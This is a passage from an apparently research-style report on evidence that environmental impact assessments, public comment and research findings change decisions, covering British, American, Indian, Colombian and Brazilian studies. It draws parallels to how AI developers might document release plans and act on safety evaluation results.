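| Documents and a reconstruction of the case | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Participants' own interpretation | 6 | 2 | 1 |

(The last row adds up to nine because one case had no authorisation decision.)

The share of EIAs judged effective rose from 20 percent based on the documents to 40 percent after the cases were reconstructed, and to 60 percent when participants gave their own view. The first increase came from resolving uncertain cases, which fell from three to one, while the number of ineffective EIAs stayed at five. That number fell to two only with the participants' views, so participants apparently saw an effect in cases where neither the documents nor the reconstruction had revealed one.

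The practitioners may have known about influence that the documents didn't record, or they may have overestimated the EIA's effect. The review cannot show which, and with only ten cases, reclassifying one would change the result by ten percentage points. It does suggest that document-based and interview-based studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same projects.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

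Many of the people who answer these surveys earn their living from EIA. Cashmore and colleagues count 280 British consultancies with specific expertise in it. Surveys tend to conclude that EIA does good and would do more with better resources, which led the researcher Lars Emmelin to ask, "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" The sponsors often have a stake too. The IAIA helped to run the study that Sadler directed, and the Flemish environment department paid for the Flanders survey. In Britain, IEMA, a professional body for people who work in EIA, cites its own 2010 survey in *Making an impact*. Over two-thirds of respondents said that the EU's EIA Directive "always or often" helps to protect the environment.

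Sadler replies that specialists tend to be self-critical, and 56 percent in that survey did say that practitioners monitored projects poorly or very poorly after approval. But this kind of criticism fits with professional interest, because it is easier for a specialist to say that the work needs more money than to say that it makes no difference. When Sadler's respondents explained what held back good practice, 61 percent called budget restrictions very limiting.

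Personal involvement in an assessment may also affect how people judge it. Cashmore and colleagues describe a 1993 British study by Kobus and Lee in which planning officers considered 70 percent of EIA reports satisfactory. When the researchers applied a standard set of review criteria, only 23 percent passed. Whether an officer had been consulted about the scope of a study significantly affected the officer's opinion of its quality, but not its score under the standard criteria.

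The results also depend on who answered. Only about 15 percent of IAIA members returned Sadler's questionnaire. If members answered as the whole sample did, about 10 percent of the membership called EIA influential. The other 85 percent did not reply, so the true share who consider it influential could be anywhere from 10 to 95 percent. In Namibia, the researchers sent a survey link to 300 people in an environment ministry's database and asked them to share it, so the response rate is unknown. About a tenth of those who answered had never worked on an EIA project. Respondents to the 2011 British survey were recruited mostly through professional bodies, and 34 percent worked for consultancies but only 8 percent for private developers.

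Different groups also give different answers. Government respondents in Namibia were more optimistic than academics. *Scholar and practitioner views on science in environmental assessment* (2018), a survey of 35 scholars and 21 practitioners, found the scholars less satisfied with the quality of the science. In a 1996 study for Britain's Department of the Environment, 80 percent of the 15 planning officers said EIA had much or some influence on the decision, compared with 37 percent of the 22 consultees, the outside bodies that comment on proposals. Another 36 percent of the consultees, but none of the officers, said they didn't know. The officers may have exaggerated EIA's influence, but they were also closer to the decision.

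Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta handled sampling better than most. They approached six kinds of participant for each project, including members of the public who had commented on it, and 95 percent responded. But their figure of 79 percent is based on answers from developers and authorities.

Hindsight is harder to allow for, because it could bias the answers in either direction. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was bound to happen. A planning officer who approved a quarry two years ago may now feel that approval was never in doubt, and so say the EIA made no difference. Some of the 47 percent in Wood and Jones's study could have been in this position. If the quarry later polluted a stream, as the EIS had warned, the same officer might remember the warning as more influential than it was. These surveys asked officials for their views after the event and had no record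 of what each had intended to do before reading the EIS.

The answer scales are also vague, and people may mean different things by "moderate". Sadler's scale ran from "very influential" through "moderately" and "marginally influential" to "no influence", so three of the four options meant some influence. The Namibian scale was similar, with a fifth option for no opinion. The British survey of 2011 offered five descriptions of EIA's main effect, only one of which was no effect. Someone who thinks EIA achieves almost nothing can honestly choose "marginally influential" or "limited changes" and be counted among those who see some effect.

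Labels such as "minor" and "major" cause the same problem when researchers apply them to project changes. In a 1996 study of 18 EISs, researchers rated three-quarters of British modifications as of major significance, most German ones as moderate and most Spanish ones as minor. Different researchers examined each country, so the contrast may be due to their standards. In Kobus and Lee's study, only about a fifth of the modified British projects underwent major changes. Both samples were small, but a difference this large is probably due partly to what each team meant by "major".

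The last of these problems is social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that sounds responsible. An official who says that an EIS had no influence may seem to be admitting neglect of a legal duty, even if nothing in the document warranted a different decision. According to Cashmore and colleagues, decision-makers rarely read the whole report. Those in Gwilliam's survey found it too long in 44 percent of cases, and said they didn't read more mainly because they lacked time and technical expertise. An official who had only skimmed the report would find it awkward to tell an interviewer that it was decisive, and more awkward to say that it was irrelevant, so "some influence" is a comfortable answer. Executives at an AI company have similar reasons to say that safety tests affect their releases.

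### What participants know

Some kinds of influence are visible only to the people involved. Suppose a developer's ecologist warns in an early meeting that the preferred site is a breeding ground for rare newts, and the developer chooses another field. A researcher who compares the draft environmental impact statement with the final one will miss this change, because both describe a project on the second field.

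Early changes seem to be common. In Wood and Jones's study, 31 percent of projects changed only before the EIS was published and 16 percent only afterwards. In the 2011 British survey, 10 percent of respondents said that expecting an EIA always affected the early stages of decision-making, nearly a third said it often did, and 38 percent said it sometimes did. Olde Wolbers and colleagues summarise a Dutch survey from the same year in which professionals thought that anticipating an EIA did more to make decisions greener than later corrections did. They add that this survey measured perceived effects, not actual ones.

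Deterrence is even harder to document. When EIA effectively deters developers from proposing harmful projects, planning officers will correctly report that it seldom reverses a decision. The small number of reversals in Wood and Jones's study is therefore compatible with a large effect on what developers propose. Only developers could report that effect, and the study's 3 percent figure came from planning officers.

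Olde Wolbers and colleagues tried to measure anticipation directly. They studied the files of 40 randomly sampled recent Dutch procedures, most of them assessments of public plans such as zoning schemes. They also interviewed 33 people by telephone, because files do not record what people were thinking. Among other things, they asked whether respondents would have acted differently if the law had not required an EIA. This goes further than asking officers to imagine one decision without its EIA, because respondents must also imagine not expecting an assessment.

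About half of the respondents said they would have acted differently without the requirement to do an environmental impact assessment. One explained that "you feel that you are being judged", and another said they would have moved faster under political pressure. All but one of the private developers said they would have acted differently, although only five interviews were with people on the developer's side. The developers' answers deserve some weight, because a company that wants to look responsible has reason to say that it would have protected the environment anyway. But a company that dislikes the requirement has reason to stress the extra work it caused.

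When officials described what they would have done differently without the legal requirement to carry out an assessment, they mostly said they would have studied fewer alternatives or examined the environmental effects in less detail. So the requirement mainly led them to assess more, which does not establish that they would have approved a different plan without it. Many respondents found the question difficult and hesitated over their answers. They were sure the requirement mattered, but they didn't think anyone would have ignored the environment without it.

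Interviews are more useful when they produce checkable claims. A researcher can check a statement that engineers moved a road after a bat survey against the survey's date and the engineers' earlier drawings, but cannot follow up a rating of "moderately effective". In Namibia, a scientist at the EIA authority told Nakwaya-Jacobus and colleagues that officials had used the EIA reports in deciding to stop a phosphate mining development. Other interviewees called the process a "one-man show" because the final decision rests with a single environmental commissioner. A researcher could therefore look for the commissioner's reasons for stopping the mine and check whether the commissioner had the reports before deciding.

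## What changes between draft and final assessments

Interviews depend on memory, but environmental review also leaves dated documents. In the United States, a federal agency has normally published a draft environmental impact statement (EIS), taken comments for about 45 days, published a final version and then signed a record of decision that explains its choice. A researcher can treat the draft as the plan before outside scrutiny, and the final EIS and record of decision as the plan after it. The researcher can then list the differences with the agency's reason for each, and others can check the list against the documents.

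Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, describe a draft land-use plan that the Bureau of Land Management published in July 2004 for the area around Price, Utah. The draft mistakenly left out four places that might have qualified for special protection. Commenters sent in evidence about them, and the Bureau wrote a supplement to consider them. The dates and documents connect the comments to a change in the analysis, but they don't show that the comments produced a more protective plan. The plan that the Bureau approved in 2008 gave this kind of protection to over 50,000 fewer acres than the old plan.

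### Changes that agencies credit to comments

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 American EIS processes spanning 22 years for changes to the alternatives, the mitigation plans, and the preferred alternative, which is the option the agency favours. It also recorded whether the agency named public comments as the reason for a change.

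| Change | How often it happened | How often the agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| Modified alternatives | 78 of 108 (72%) | 69 of 78 (88%) |
| Modified mitigation plans | 45 of 108 (42%) | 45 of 45 |
| New preferred alternative | 21 of 104 (20%) | 21 of 21 |

The 88 percent figure covers only the processes in which alternatives changed. As a share of all 108 processes, it is 64 percent. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, did not make this distinction when it wrote to the Interior Department in August 2025 that agencies credited changes in alternatives to comments "in nearly 90% of cases".

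Stava and colleagues also report that 11 percent of processes ended with an "entirely new" preferred alternative, which does not match 21 out of 104 (about 20 percent). The lower figure may leave out agencies that switched to an option already in the draft. Overall, they found that comments led to substantive changes in decisions in 62 percent of cases. Since that is slightly below the 64 percent for alternatives alone, they cannot have counted every modified alternative as a substantive change.

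That seems right, because an agency can rewrite an option it has no intention of choosing. The figures for mitigation and for the preferred alternative are better evidence of what eventually happened. But even a new preferred alternative may be another version of the same dam or pipeline, so the 20 percent is not comparable with the one British decision in 40 that planning officers thought would have gone the other way.

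The last column of the table is its weak point. Stava, Emerson and colleagues write in an op-ed that the public's ideas "led federal agencies to make substantive changes" to nearly two-thirds of projects, but they observed only that the agencies said so. Guidance from NOAA Fisheries (2008), the federal fisheries agency, lists several other reasons why a final EIS differs from a draft: the agency had not yet settled on a preferred alternative, its own staff reviewed the draft, or new studies came in. At least one of the 45 changes to mitigation very likely came about for one of those reasons alone. Perhaps agencies describe changes mostly in their replies to comments, which would lead researchers to attribute the changes to comments.

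### Predicted impacts before and after

A count of changes doesn't show how large they were or whether they helped the environment. Ruple and Capone instead compared the impacts that agencies predicted at different stages. They first studied oil and gas projects in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming, comparing each company's original proposal with the version the government approved. The approved versions were predicted to do substantially less damage. Some of the largest reductions were in the area of ground disturbed, and predicted air pollution usually fell too. The reductions were larger where the EIS considered a broader range of alternatives. Ruple and Capone accept that other causes contributed but argue that these don't fully explain the reductions.

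They then examined 16 land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management revised in the same states between 2004 and 2014. These plans determine which land is open to drilling, grazing and vehicles, and on what terms. With no company proposal to start from, they used the old plan as the baseline. The table gives averages per plan, in acres.

| Land | Old plan | Change by the draft | Draft to final EIS | Final EIS to decision | Approved plan |
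|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to cross-country driving | 616,202 | −408,564 | −1,928 | −1 | 205,709 |
| Open to drilling on standard terms | 567,856 | −93,409 | −73,075 | +19,753 | 421,125 |
| Open to drilling, but with no use of the surface | 209,533 | +100,924 | +47,296 | +1,265 | 359,017 |
| Closed to drilling leases | 171,845 | +46,267 | +25,402 | +1,549 | 245,063 |
| Areas of critical environmental concern | 73,292 | +1,045 | −13,956 | −113 | 60,269 |

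More than 99 percent of the reduction in land open to cross-country driving came before the draft, as did about 63 percent of the increase in land closed to leasing. Comparing only the draft with the decision would therefore suggest that review had almost no effect on off-road driving. Review could still have had a large effect earlier, because the public can comment during scoping, before the draft, and staff may deal in advance with objections they expect. But the Bureau was replacing old plans, and it might have restricted off-road driving even if it had not had to write an EIS.

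The last row shows why the direction of a change matters. The average area under this special designation fell by 18 percent, all of it after the draft. Ruple and Capone think the area fell partly because the State of Utah opposed such designations in its comments. The average fell by about 76,000 acres in the six Utah plans but rose in each of the other three states. Public comment can therefore lead an agency to drop a protection, and a count of changes would still record that as influence.

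However, the designation is an imperfect measure of protection. The plan for Monticello, Utah, cut the designated area from 492,077 acres to 73,492, but some of that land was already under strict rules as a possible wilderness, and the same plan closed 611,310 acres to cross-country driving. Researchers would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measured the designated area or the area closed to cross-country driving.

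The statistics are also fragile. Ruple and Capone tested 14 measures on 16 plans, looked only for reductions in harm, and did not correct for multiple tests. They call the results preliminary. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, only the result for cross-country driving would remain significant. The fall in specially designated land was not significant even without a correction. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped fund the work, though the researchers say funders had no part in it.

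### The same topics in the same proportions

In *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) studied 27 federal water and energy projects in California for which they could find the draft, the comments and the final EIS. The final statements had a median length of 520 pages, and the longest ran to 2,631, so they trained a neural network to label each sentence by topic: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, aesthetics, social and cultural resources, or climate change. They reasoned that if agencies acted on the comments, the final EIS should devote a larger share of its text than the draft did to the topics commenters cared about.

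No topic's share of the text changed by a statistically significant amount between draft and final, even though the mix of topics in the comments often differed from the mix in the draft. Ulibarri and colleagues say this result "calls into question the basic program logic of NEPA".

The two teams measured different things, so this finding need not contradict that of Stava and colleagues. Suppose a wind company moves six turbines away from an eagle's nest after the wildlife service objects. Stava and colleagues would count a modified alternative. But the chapter on birds in the final EIS would be about as long as before, so the software would detect no change. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An agency could even reverse its conclusion about an endangered species in the same number of words. However, they saw no substantial reversals in the cases they read by hand, and don't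 expect that many exist.

Their method had other limitations. They removed the appendices, where agencies usually answer comments, and fewer than half of the sentences in any final EIS fell under one of the seven topics. With 27 projects, a significance test could also miss a modest shift. The study is good evidence that agencies don't rebalance an EIS after public comment, but weak evidence about whether they change the project.

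### Why late changes tend to be small

Much of the work is over by the time a draft appears. In the land-use plans Ruple and Capone studied, the Bureau took an average of 2,252 days from announcing the EIS to signing the decision, and it published the draft after an average of 1,337 days. For oil and gas projects, the draft also came about three-fifths of the way through.

The draft then limits the final decision. An American official may combine parts of several alternatives, but the result has to lie within the range that the EIS considered. A proposal outside that range requires more analysis in a supplement, and the three land-use plans that needed one took about a year longer to finish than the other 13. It is much easier to change a detail of a project, such as the route of a mine's access road, than to reconsider whether to build the mine.

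Few real options may also remain by the draft stage. Ulibarri and colleagues often found that an agency had considered ten or more alternatives during scoping, but that the draft covered only the proposal, a small variation on it and doing nothing. Even where a draft described several alternatives, they thought it clear that only one or two were "truly in play". Agencies have also had about 50 years to learn what people object to, so a draft may already answer objections that would otherwise first come up in the comments.

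### Changes that would have happened anyway

The comparison also lacks a control group. Plans change for reasons other than the assessment. A final EIS comes out a year or more after the draft, and in that time the price of gas may fall or engineers may find a cheaper route.

Federal regulations also go from draft to comment to final version, and research on them gives some idea of how much text changes without prompting. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) followed 12,243 requirements, such as deadlines and reporting duties, through 29 rulemakings by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed. It also revised 51.5 percent of the rest, and most of its revisions were to requirements that no commenter had mentioned.

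The 17.5-point difference between the groups is a more reasonable estimate of the comments' influence than 69 percent, which would credit comments with every revision to a heavily discussed requirement. Even that difference may mostly reflect differences between contentious rules and quiet ones. Within the same rulemaking, the association was smaller, and the data were consistent with no association. The pattern may differ for environmental statements, but Stava and colleagues have no comparison figure like the 51.5 percent to subtract from theirs.

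An agency's own explanation doesn't settle why an assessment changed, either. Agencies have to answer comments, and guidance from the U.S. Department of Energy (2004) says that the department cannot complete an EIS until it has done so. An agency can easily credit the public for a change, and doing so makes the process look worthwhile. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) mentions an EIS from 2020 that drew about 59,000 comments, and at least one of them probably asked for what the agency had already decided to do. Agencies also mention comments without acting on them. Fan and Yao cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no responsive change to the rule.

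Wording can provide firmer evidence. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on American regulations, used a language model to compare 1,000 pairs of comments and provisions. In 13.8 percent of pairs, the model judged that the final rule had adopted specific phrasing from the comment that was missing from the proposal, and a human checker confirmed four-fifths of those judgements. In another 15.8 percent, it judged that the agency had addressed the concern in its own words. In 35.0 percent the comment and the provision merely shared a topic, and in 35.4 percent the agency had rejected the suggestion. A distinctive phrase that passes from a comment into a rule is close to a smoking gun in process tracing. But most influence probably leaves no such phrase, so the method will miss much of it.

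A developer or agency can also create changes on purpose. A company that wants 200 gas wells may propose 300 and give up 100 after the comments come in. An agency may include an extreme alternative just to drop it publicly. Either would count as an improvement between draft and final, although dropping the alternative would not change the project at all. To detect these tactics, a researcher needs evidence from before the draft, such as the company's budget or the number of drilling rigs it had hired.

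### The analysis and everything around it

Even if a researcher could rule all of this out and show that the review had caused a change, it would still be unclear which part of the review was responsible. Between a draft and a decision, specialists predict effects, the public comments, other agencies object, newspapers report and lawyers prepare to sue. Other laws also apply to the same project, and Ruple and Capone quote the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, as saying that work under NEPA is "hard to separate" from reviews under laws such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. A company that cuts its predicted air pollution during an EIS may only be doing what its air permit would have required.

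The threat of a lawsuit affects this evidence by giving agencies a strong reason to show on paper that they listened. According to *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026), no one has ever successfully challenged the substance of an agency's decision under the Act, so opponents have to attack the procedure. Opponents of development are not the only people who sue. Offices in Colorado and Montana cut the mileage of routes open to vehicles by more than 31 percent, while those in Utah cut it by much less, and one Utah office increased it by 29 percent. Ruple and Capone suspect that the Bureau was wary of Utah, which later went to court over some 14,500 claimed rights of way.

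Some evidence suggests that the document matters less than the activity around it. Ulibarri and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Hansen and colleagues in which the EIS itself had little effect on regulators' final decisions, but the working group formed to prepare it did influence them. Comparing draft and final assessments cannot separate these two effects. The results reflect assessment combined with publicity, argument and legal risk, so they would be a poor guide to how the same analysis affects decisions when a company runs it in private.

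In the United States, draft and final assessments may also be getting harder to compare. Clean Air Task Force's *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025) reports that the Departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture have made it optional to publish a draft for comment. If an agency skips this step, researchers have no public draft to compare with the final assessment. The projects for which agencies still publish drafts may be unusual, perhaps because they are the most controversial, which would make it harder to generalise from them.

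### A draft for AI releases

AI developers publish something like a final EIS without a draft. A system card leaves out what the company planned to release before it saw the test results, so a reader can't tell whether the company added a filter for biology questions because of the tests or had already planned it.

The missing document is a release plan, written and dated before the results come in. It would have to be specific enough for readers to tell whether the actual release departed from it. That means stating which version of the model the company will release, on what date, to which users, with which tools and safeguards, and how its own staff will use it first. Suppose a company writes on 1 March that all paying customers will get the model on 20 March, with the ability to run code. On 12 March a test shows that the model can break into a well-defended network. On 18 March the company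 decides to launch on the 20th as planned, but to let only verified customers run code. An outsider who has the plan, the result and the decision can see one change and a plausible reason for it. The company could then record in a decision log whether the test result was the reason, or whether it had run short of computing power.

The weaknesses of the environmental version would carry over. Developers test models throughout training, so a plan from 1 March would already reflect what they learned in January, and the largest effects might come before it, as with the off-road vehicles. To capture earlier effects, a company could write a new plan before each major round of tests and keep the old ones. A company could also make its evaluations look more influential by proposing a launch without safeguards that it always meant to add. One check would be whether anyone had done the engineering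 work for the launch described in the plan. Someone outside the launch team should hold the dated copy so that the team can't edit it after seeing the results.

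## Experiments and natural experiments on whether evidence changes decisions

A dated release plan can show that a company changed its launch after a test, but not that the test caused the change. Showing causation requires a comparison group of similar decisions made over the same period without the test. Random assignment gives the best comparison. When that isn't possible, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which a new law or an accident of timing affects some cases but not similar ones.

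Experiments and natural experiments are rare in research on environmental impact assessment (EIA). The law usually requires an assessment for every project above a certain size, so few comparable projects go without one. Governments are also hard to recruit. Pande and Sudarshan (2019), in *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process*, describe how they first planned a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, and then a partnership with India's Ministry of Mines. Neither went ahead, so they studied a change in the law instead. They knew of no earlier quantitative study of what public hearings achieve.

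### Public hearings for Indian mines

Indian mines need an environmental clearance, which the authorities grant or refuse after reviewing an environmental impact assessment (EIA). Under rules from 1994, mines over 5 hectares needed a clearance, but only those over 25 hectares needed a public hearing. On 14 September 2006, the government extended the hearing requirement to all mines over 5 hectares. A company now had to release its draft EIA, present it at a public meeting led by a senior district official, and address people's concerns in the final version.

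The government changed other parts of the process at the same time, for example by setting up expert committees to review applications, so comparing small mines before and after 2006 would not isolate the effect of hearings. Pande and Sudarshan therefore compared them with mines of 25 to 50 hectares, which went through the same changes but had held hearings all along. They subtracted the change in outcomes for the larger mines from the change for the small ones, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount if the government had not changed the hearing rule.

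After the reform, the time taken to grant a clearance fell by about 31 percent for the larger mines but, according to the study's regression, by only about 10 percent for the small ones. Clearances for small mines therefore took about 30 percent longer than if their times had fallen as much as the larger mines' did, although a gap of that size could easily be chance in a sample of 134 mines (68 small and 66 larger). Without subtracting the change among larger mines, a reader might conclude that hearings speed up clearances.

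Most of the environmental data came from satellites, which measured fine-particle air pollution and vegetation at each site. A sudden drop in vegetation showed when a company had cleared the land, which it may legally do only after getting its clearance. River water data came from monitoring stations, some far from the mine, and cost data came from the companies. The main analysis found no statistically significant effect of hearings on any outcome. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's standard errors, gives the range of effects that the data cannot rule out.

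| Outcome | Estimated effect of requiring a hearing | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clearance | 30% longer | 12% shorter to 93% longer |
| Change in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | +0.9 | −1.6 to +3.3 |
| Change in organic river pollution (milligrams per litre) | +0.2 | −1.1 to +1.4 |
| Chance that the company waited for clearance before clearing land | +7.5 points | −32 to +47 points |

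Some of these ranges are wide enough to include large effects in either direction. Pande and Sudarshan calculate that if hearings had shortened the process by 20 percent, a sample of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change. Their measure of time also starts after the hearing, when the company submits its final EIA, so it leaves out any delay from the hearing itself. They had no data on jobs, schools or clinics, which villagers may have asked for and received.

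Many companies may also have held hearings in name only. In one case, India's environmental court found that a coal mine's hearing had resumed with only a few supporters present after opponents walked out. The court called it "a mockery of public hearing" and cancelled the clearance, though the study's sample did not include coal mines. Minutes of the expert committees usually record only that members discussed the issues people had raised. But in January 2015 one committee told a mining company to revise its plan after people at the hearing raised the risks to farmland and children. A hearing can evidently influence a particular mine even when researchers detect no average effect.

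All 134 mines had carried out an EIA, so even a precise estimate of zero would have applied only to hearings. All of them had also received a clearance, so the study could not measure whether hearings led to refusals. Fewer than one in 1,000 applications were refused. A test of EIA as a whole would need mines that did not carry one out. Mines just under 5 hectares are the obvious candidates, but they cannot provide a valid comparison because of how companies responded to the reform.

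### Staying under the threshold

Mines under 5 hectares needed no clearance until 2012, when the Supreme Court extended the requirement to them. Between 2006 and 2007, the number of new leases for mines of 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number for mines of 5 hectares or less rose by 242. Pande and Sudarshan point out that companies would produce this pattern by splitting mines of around 15 hectares into three. If the whole drop of 73 came from such splitting, it would account for 219 of the 242 additional small leases.

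Some mines were therefore small because their owners wanted to avoid assessment, and those owners may have had the most to hide. Comparing these mines with those just above 5 hectares would confuse the effect of an EIA with the owners' reasons for avoiding one. This was less of a problem at the 25-hectare line, where about two more mines in the sample were just below it before the reform than afterwards.

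This is anticipatory influence, but it may have harmed the environment. *Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants* (Balietti, Page and colleagues, 2018) examined Indian leases from 2000 to 2013 and found more deforestation per leased hectare in districts with a higher proportion of small mines. Those districts may have differed in other ways too.

Politics also affected the official decisions. *Understanding Regulatory Cost and Effectiveness* (Pande and Sudarshan, 2017) found that the clearance process was stricter for riskier mines but favoured mines in politically aligned areas. In 2016 India extended clearance to small sand mines and let district collectors, who are senior local officials, decide on the permits. *The political economy of environmental regulation* reports that collectors then changed posts more often in districts suited to mining, and interprets the transfers as a way for politicians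 to control collectors. If politicians can replace an official who takes an assessment seriously, the assessment has little chance of changing a decision.

### Combinations of conditions on Colombian toll roads

Where no change in the law divides projects into groups, researchers can still compare a few dozen projects using qualitative comparative analysis. In the "fuzzy-set" version, they score each project from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to a set, such as roads with many bidders or roads with an effective EIA. They then look for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. These combinations may differ between projects, which an average effect would hide.

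Castelblanco, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Impact Assessment Effectiveness in Public-Private Partnerships*, applied the method to 28 Colombian toll roads. In such partnerships the company that wins the contract is usually responsible for the EIA, so it resembles an AI developer more than a planning authority does. The conditions included the number of consultants, the cost and location of the road, the number of bidders and the involvement of local communities. They judged effectiveness on four dimensions: procedural effectiveness, substantive effectiveness, the time and money spent, and whether the policy met its goals.

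No single combination ensured effectiveness on all four. Much depended on people outside the winning company, namely consultants, communities and, more surprisingly, the losing bidders. A losing bidder that has prepared a detailed proposal knows where the environmental problems are and can hold the winner to account.

These results describe what tends to accompany an effective EIA among roads that all had one, so they can't show what would have happened to a road without an EIA. The sample of 28 cases is also small for this kind of search. Even six yes-or-no conditions produce 64 possible combinations, so most combinations would have no road in the sample.

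### Brazilian mayors and research findings

Researchers can more easily randomise who hears about the evidence than randomise the assessment itself. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy*, working with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds conferences for mayors. Brazilian mayors have considerable personal power over local policy, so researchers can see whether changing one person's mind changes what a government does.

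At a conference in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, including one in Peru where a simple reminder had raised it by 10 percent. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

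The random invitation matters because mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on collecting taxes. The effect averaged about 4 points across everyone invited. The research findings may not have caused all of it. Some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The session could also have reminded mayors that tax collection matters. That might have led them to adopt other measures too, but the researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time.

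A separate experiment measured beliefs by asking 764 officials, about half of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then showed most of them the result of a real trial. On average, officials moved their estimates about 31 percent of the way towards the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They gave more weight to larger trials, but the difference was much smaller than in a simple statistical model. A Colombian trial with 1,420 participants had about 1.8 times the relative weight of a Jamaican one with 130, compared with almost 11 times in the model.

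Officials changed their beliefs about as much after disappointing results as after encouraging ones. Hjort and colleagues contrast this with a study by Vivalt and Coville in which policymakers responded more strongly to good news. The finding is mildly reassuring for evaluators with bad results to report, but the experiment recorded beliefs within minutes and did not require officials to give anything up. The experiment that measured actual policy used a finding that was easy to like. The researchers chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial, and the letters bring in money that mayors want.

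### American cities and their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Unlike the mayors, who heard about other people's research, these cities had evidence from their own residents, and their staff had helped to design the tests. The trials tested "nudges", small changes in how a message is worded or presented. In one, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simplified version, then compared how many paid.

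The cities later used a tested nudge in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. A city might have rewritten its letter without a trial, so a better test of the trials' influence is whether cities were more likely to adopt the nudges that worked. By that test, the results mattered little. Cities adopted 30 percent of the nudges with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 percent of the rest. Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of trials.

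| | Significant positive result | Other result | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| All messages | 10 of 33 adopted | 10 of 40 | 20 of 73 (27%) |

Where a letter already went out every year, someone had to decide what it would say, and the trial result appears to have guided that choice. Where the city had created the message for the trial, staff usually stopped sending anything after the trial, even in two cases where the message had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. They asked 118 people, mostly researchers and nudge-unit staff, to predict the gap in adoption between existing and new messages. The average guess was 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

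The researchers did not randomly assign messages to be new or old, so departments that already sent letters may have been better at adopting things in general. The gap was just as large between trials in the same city, which counts against this explanation. It was also almost the same for emails as for paper letters, so printing costs don't explain it. The evidence that results matter for existing messages is weaker, because it comes from only 21 trials, and adoption in those trials followed statistical significance more closely than effect size.

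City officials gave a similar account when the researchers asked what would help them adopt successful nudges. They rated priority from senior decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. If the effects in the trials persisted, the cities achieved about a third of the improvement possible from adopting every nudge with a positive effect.

The trials may also have had wider effects. In 22 percent of cases, officials said that a trial had inspired the city to use similar wording elsewhere or run more trials of its own. This looks like conceptual use, and officials reported it more often after statistically significant results. However, the evidence is self-reported, and DellaVigna and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

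They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs of the same pattern. The session seemed more likely to persuade municipalities to improve a letter they already sent than to persuade others to start sending one. That estimate is imprecise, and a different model fits the data about as well.

### What carries over to AI developers

In the Brazilian and American studies, acting on the evidence took little effort. A mayor had to approve a letter that would bring in revenue, and a city department had to change a few paragraphs. A safety evaluation can produce similar findings, such as that an existing filter misses requests in a particular language. The developer already maintains the filter, and repairing it takes few resources and doesn't delay the launch. If AI companies behave like American cities, they will act on most findings of this kind.

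A finding that favors stopping is harder to act on, because decision-makers have to give up something valuable. None of these experiments tested whether they would. The nearest evidence is discouraging. According to the percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report, cities went on to use a nudge after 4 of the 16 trials in which no nudge had a positive effect, although a city loses almost nothing by abandoning an attempt to improve a letter. Indian authorities, who were deciding on whole mines, refused almost no one. The beliefs experiment suggests that officials can accept a disappointing result, so acting on it may be the harder step.

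Inertia could work for or against safety, depending on what happens if nobody acts. If a model launches on a fixed date unless someone objects, a worrying result can change the decision only if someone interrupts the routine, as with the new messages in American cities. If the model can't launch until a named executive has read the results and signed, inertia delays the release. Companies could therefore run identical tests but be influenced by them to different degrees solely because their defaults differ.

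The other risk is that developers will use thresholds to avoid full testing. A rule that required full testing only for new models would give a developer a reason to call its next model an update, much as Indian companies had a reason to divide their mines. To detect this, a researcher would need a list of everything the company released, not only the models that had full tests.

Following the American study, someone could also check, without an experiment, whether AI developers act more often on alarming results than on reassuring ones. This would require a complete set of evaluations, including those that led to no action. The Behavioural Insights Team handed over the records of all its trials, and the researchers still needed a year, and an average of four exchanges with each department, to find out what the cities had done with 73 results. An AI developer has more to lose by opening its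 records, but it could answer the question about itself much faster. Randomly assigning parts of the review process would give stronger evidence.

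## Audits of impact assessments for algorithms in government and hiring

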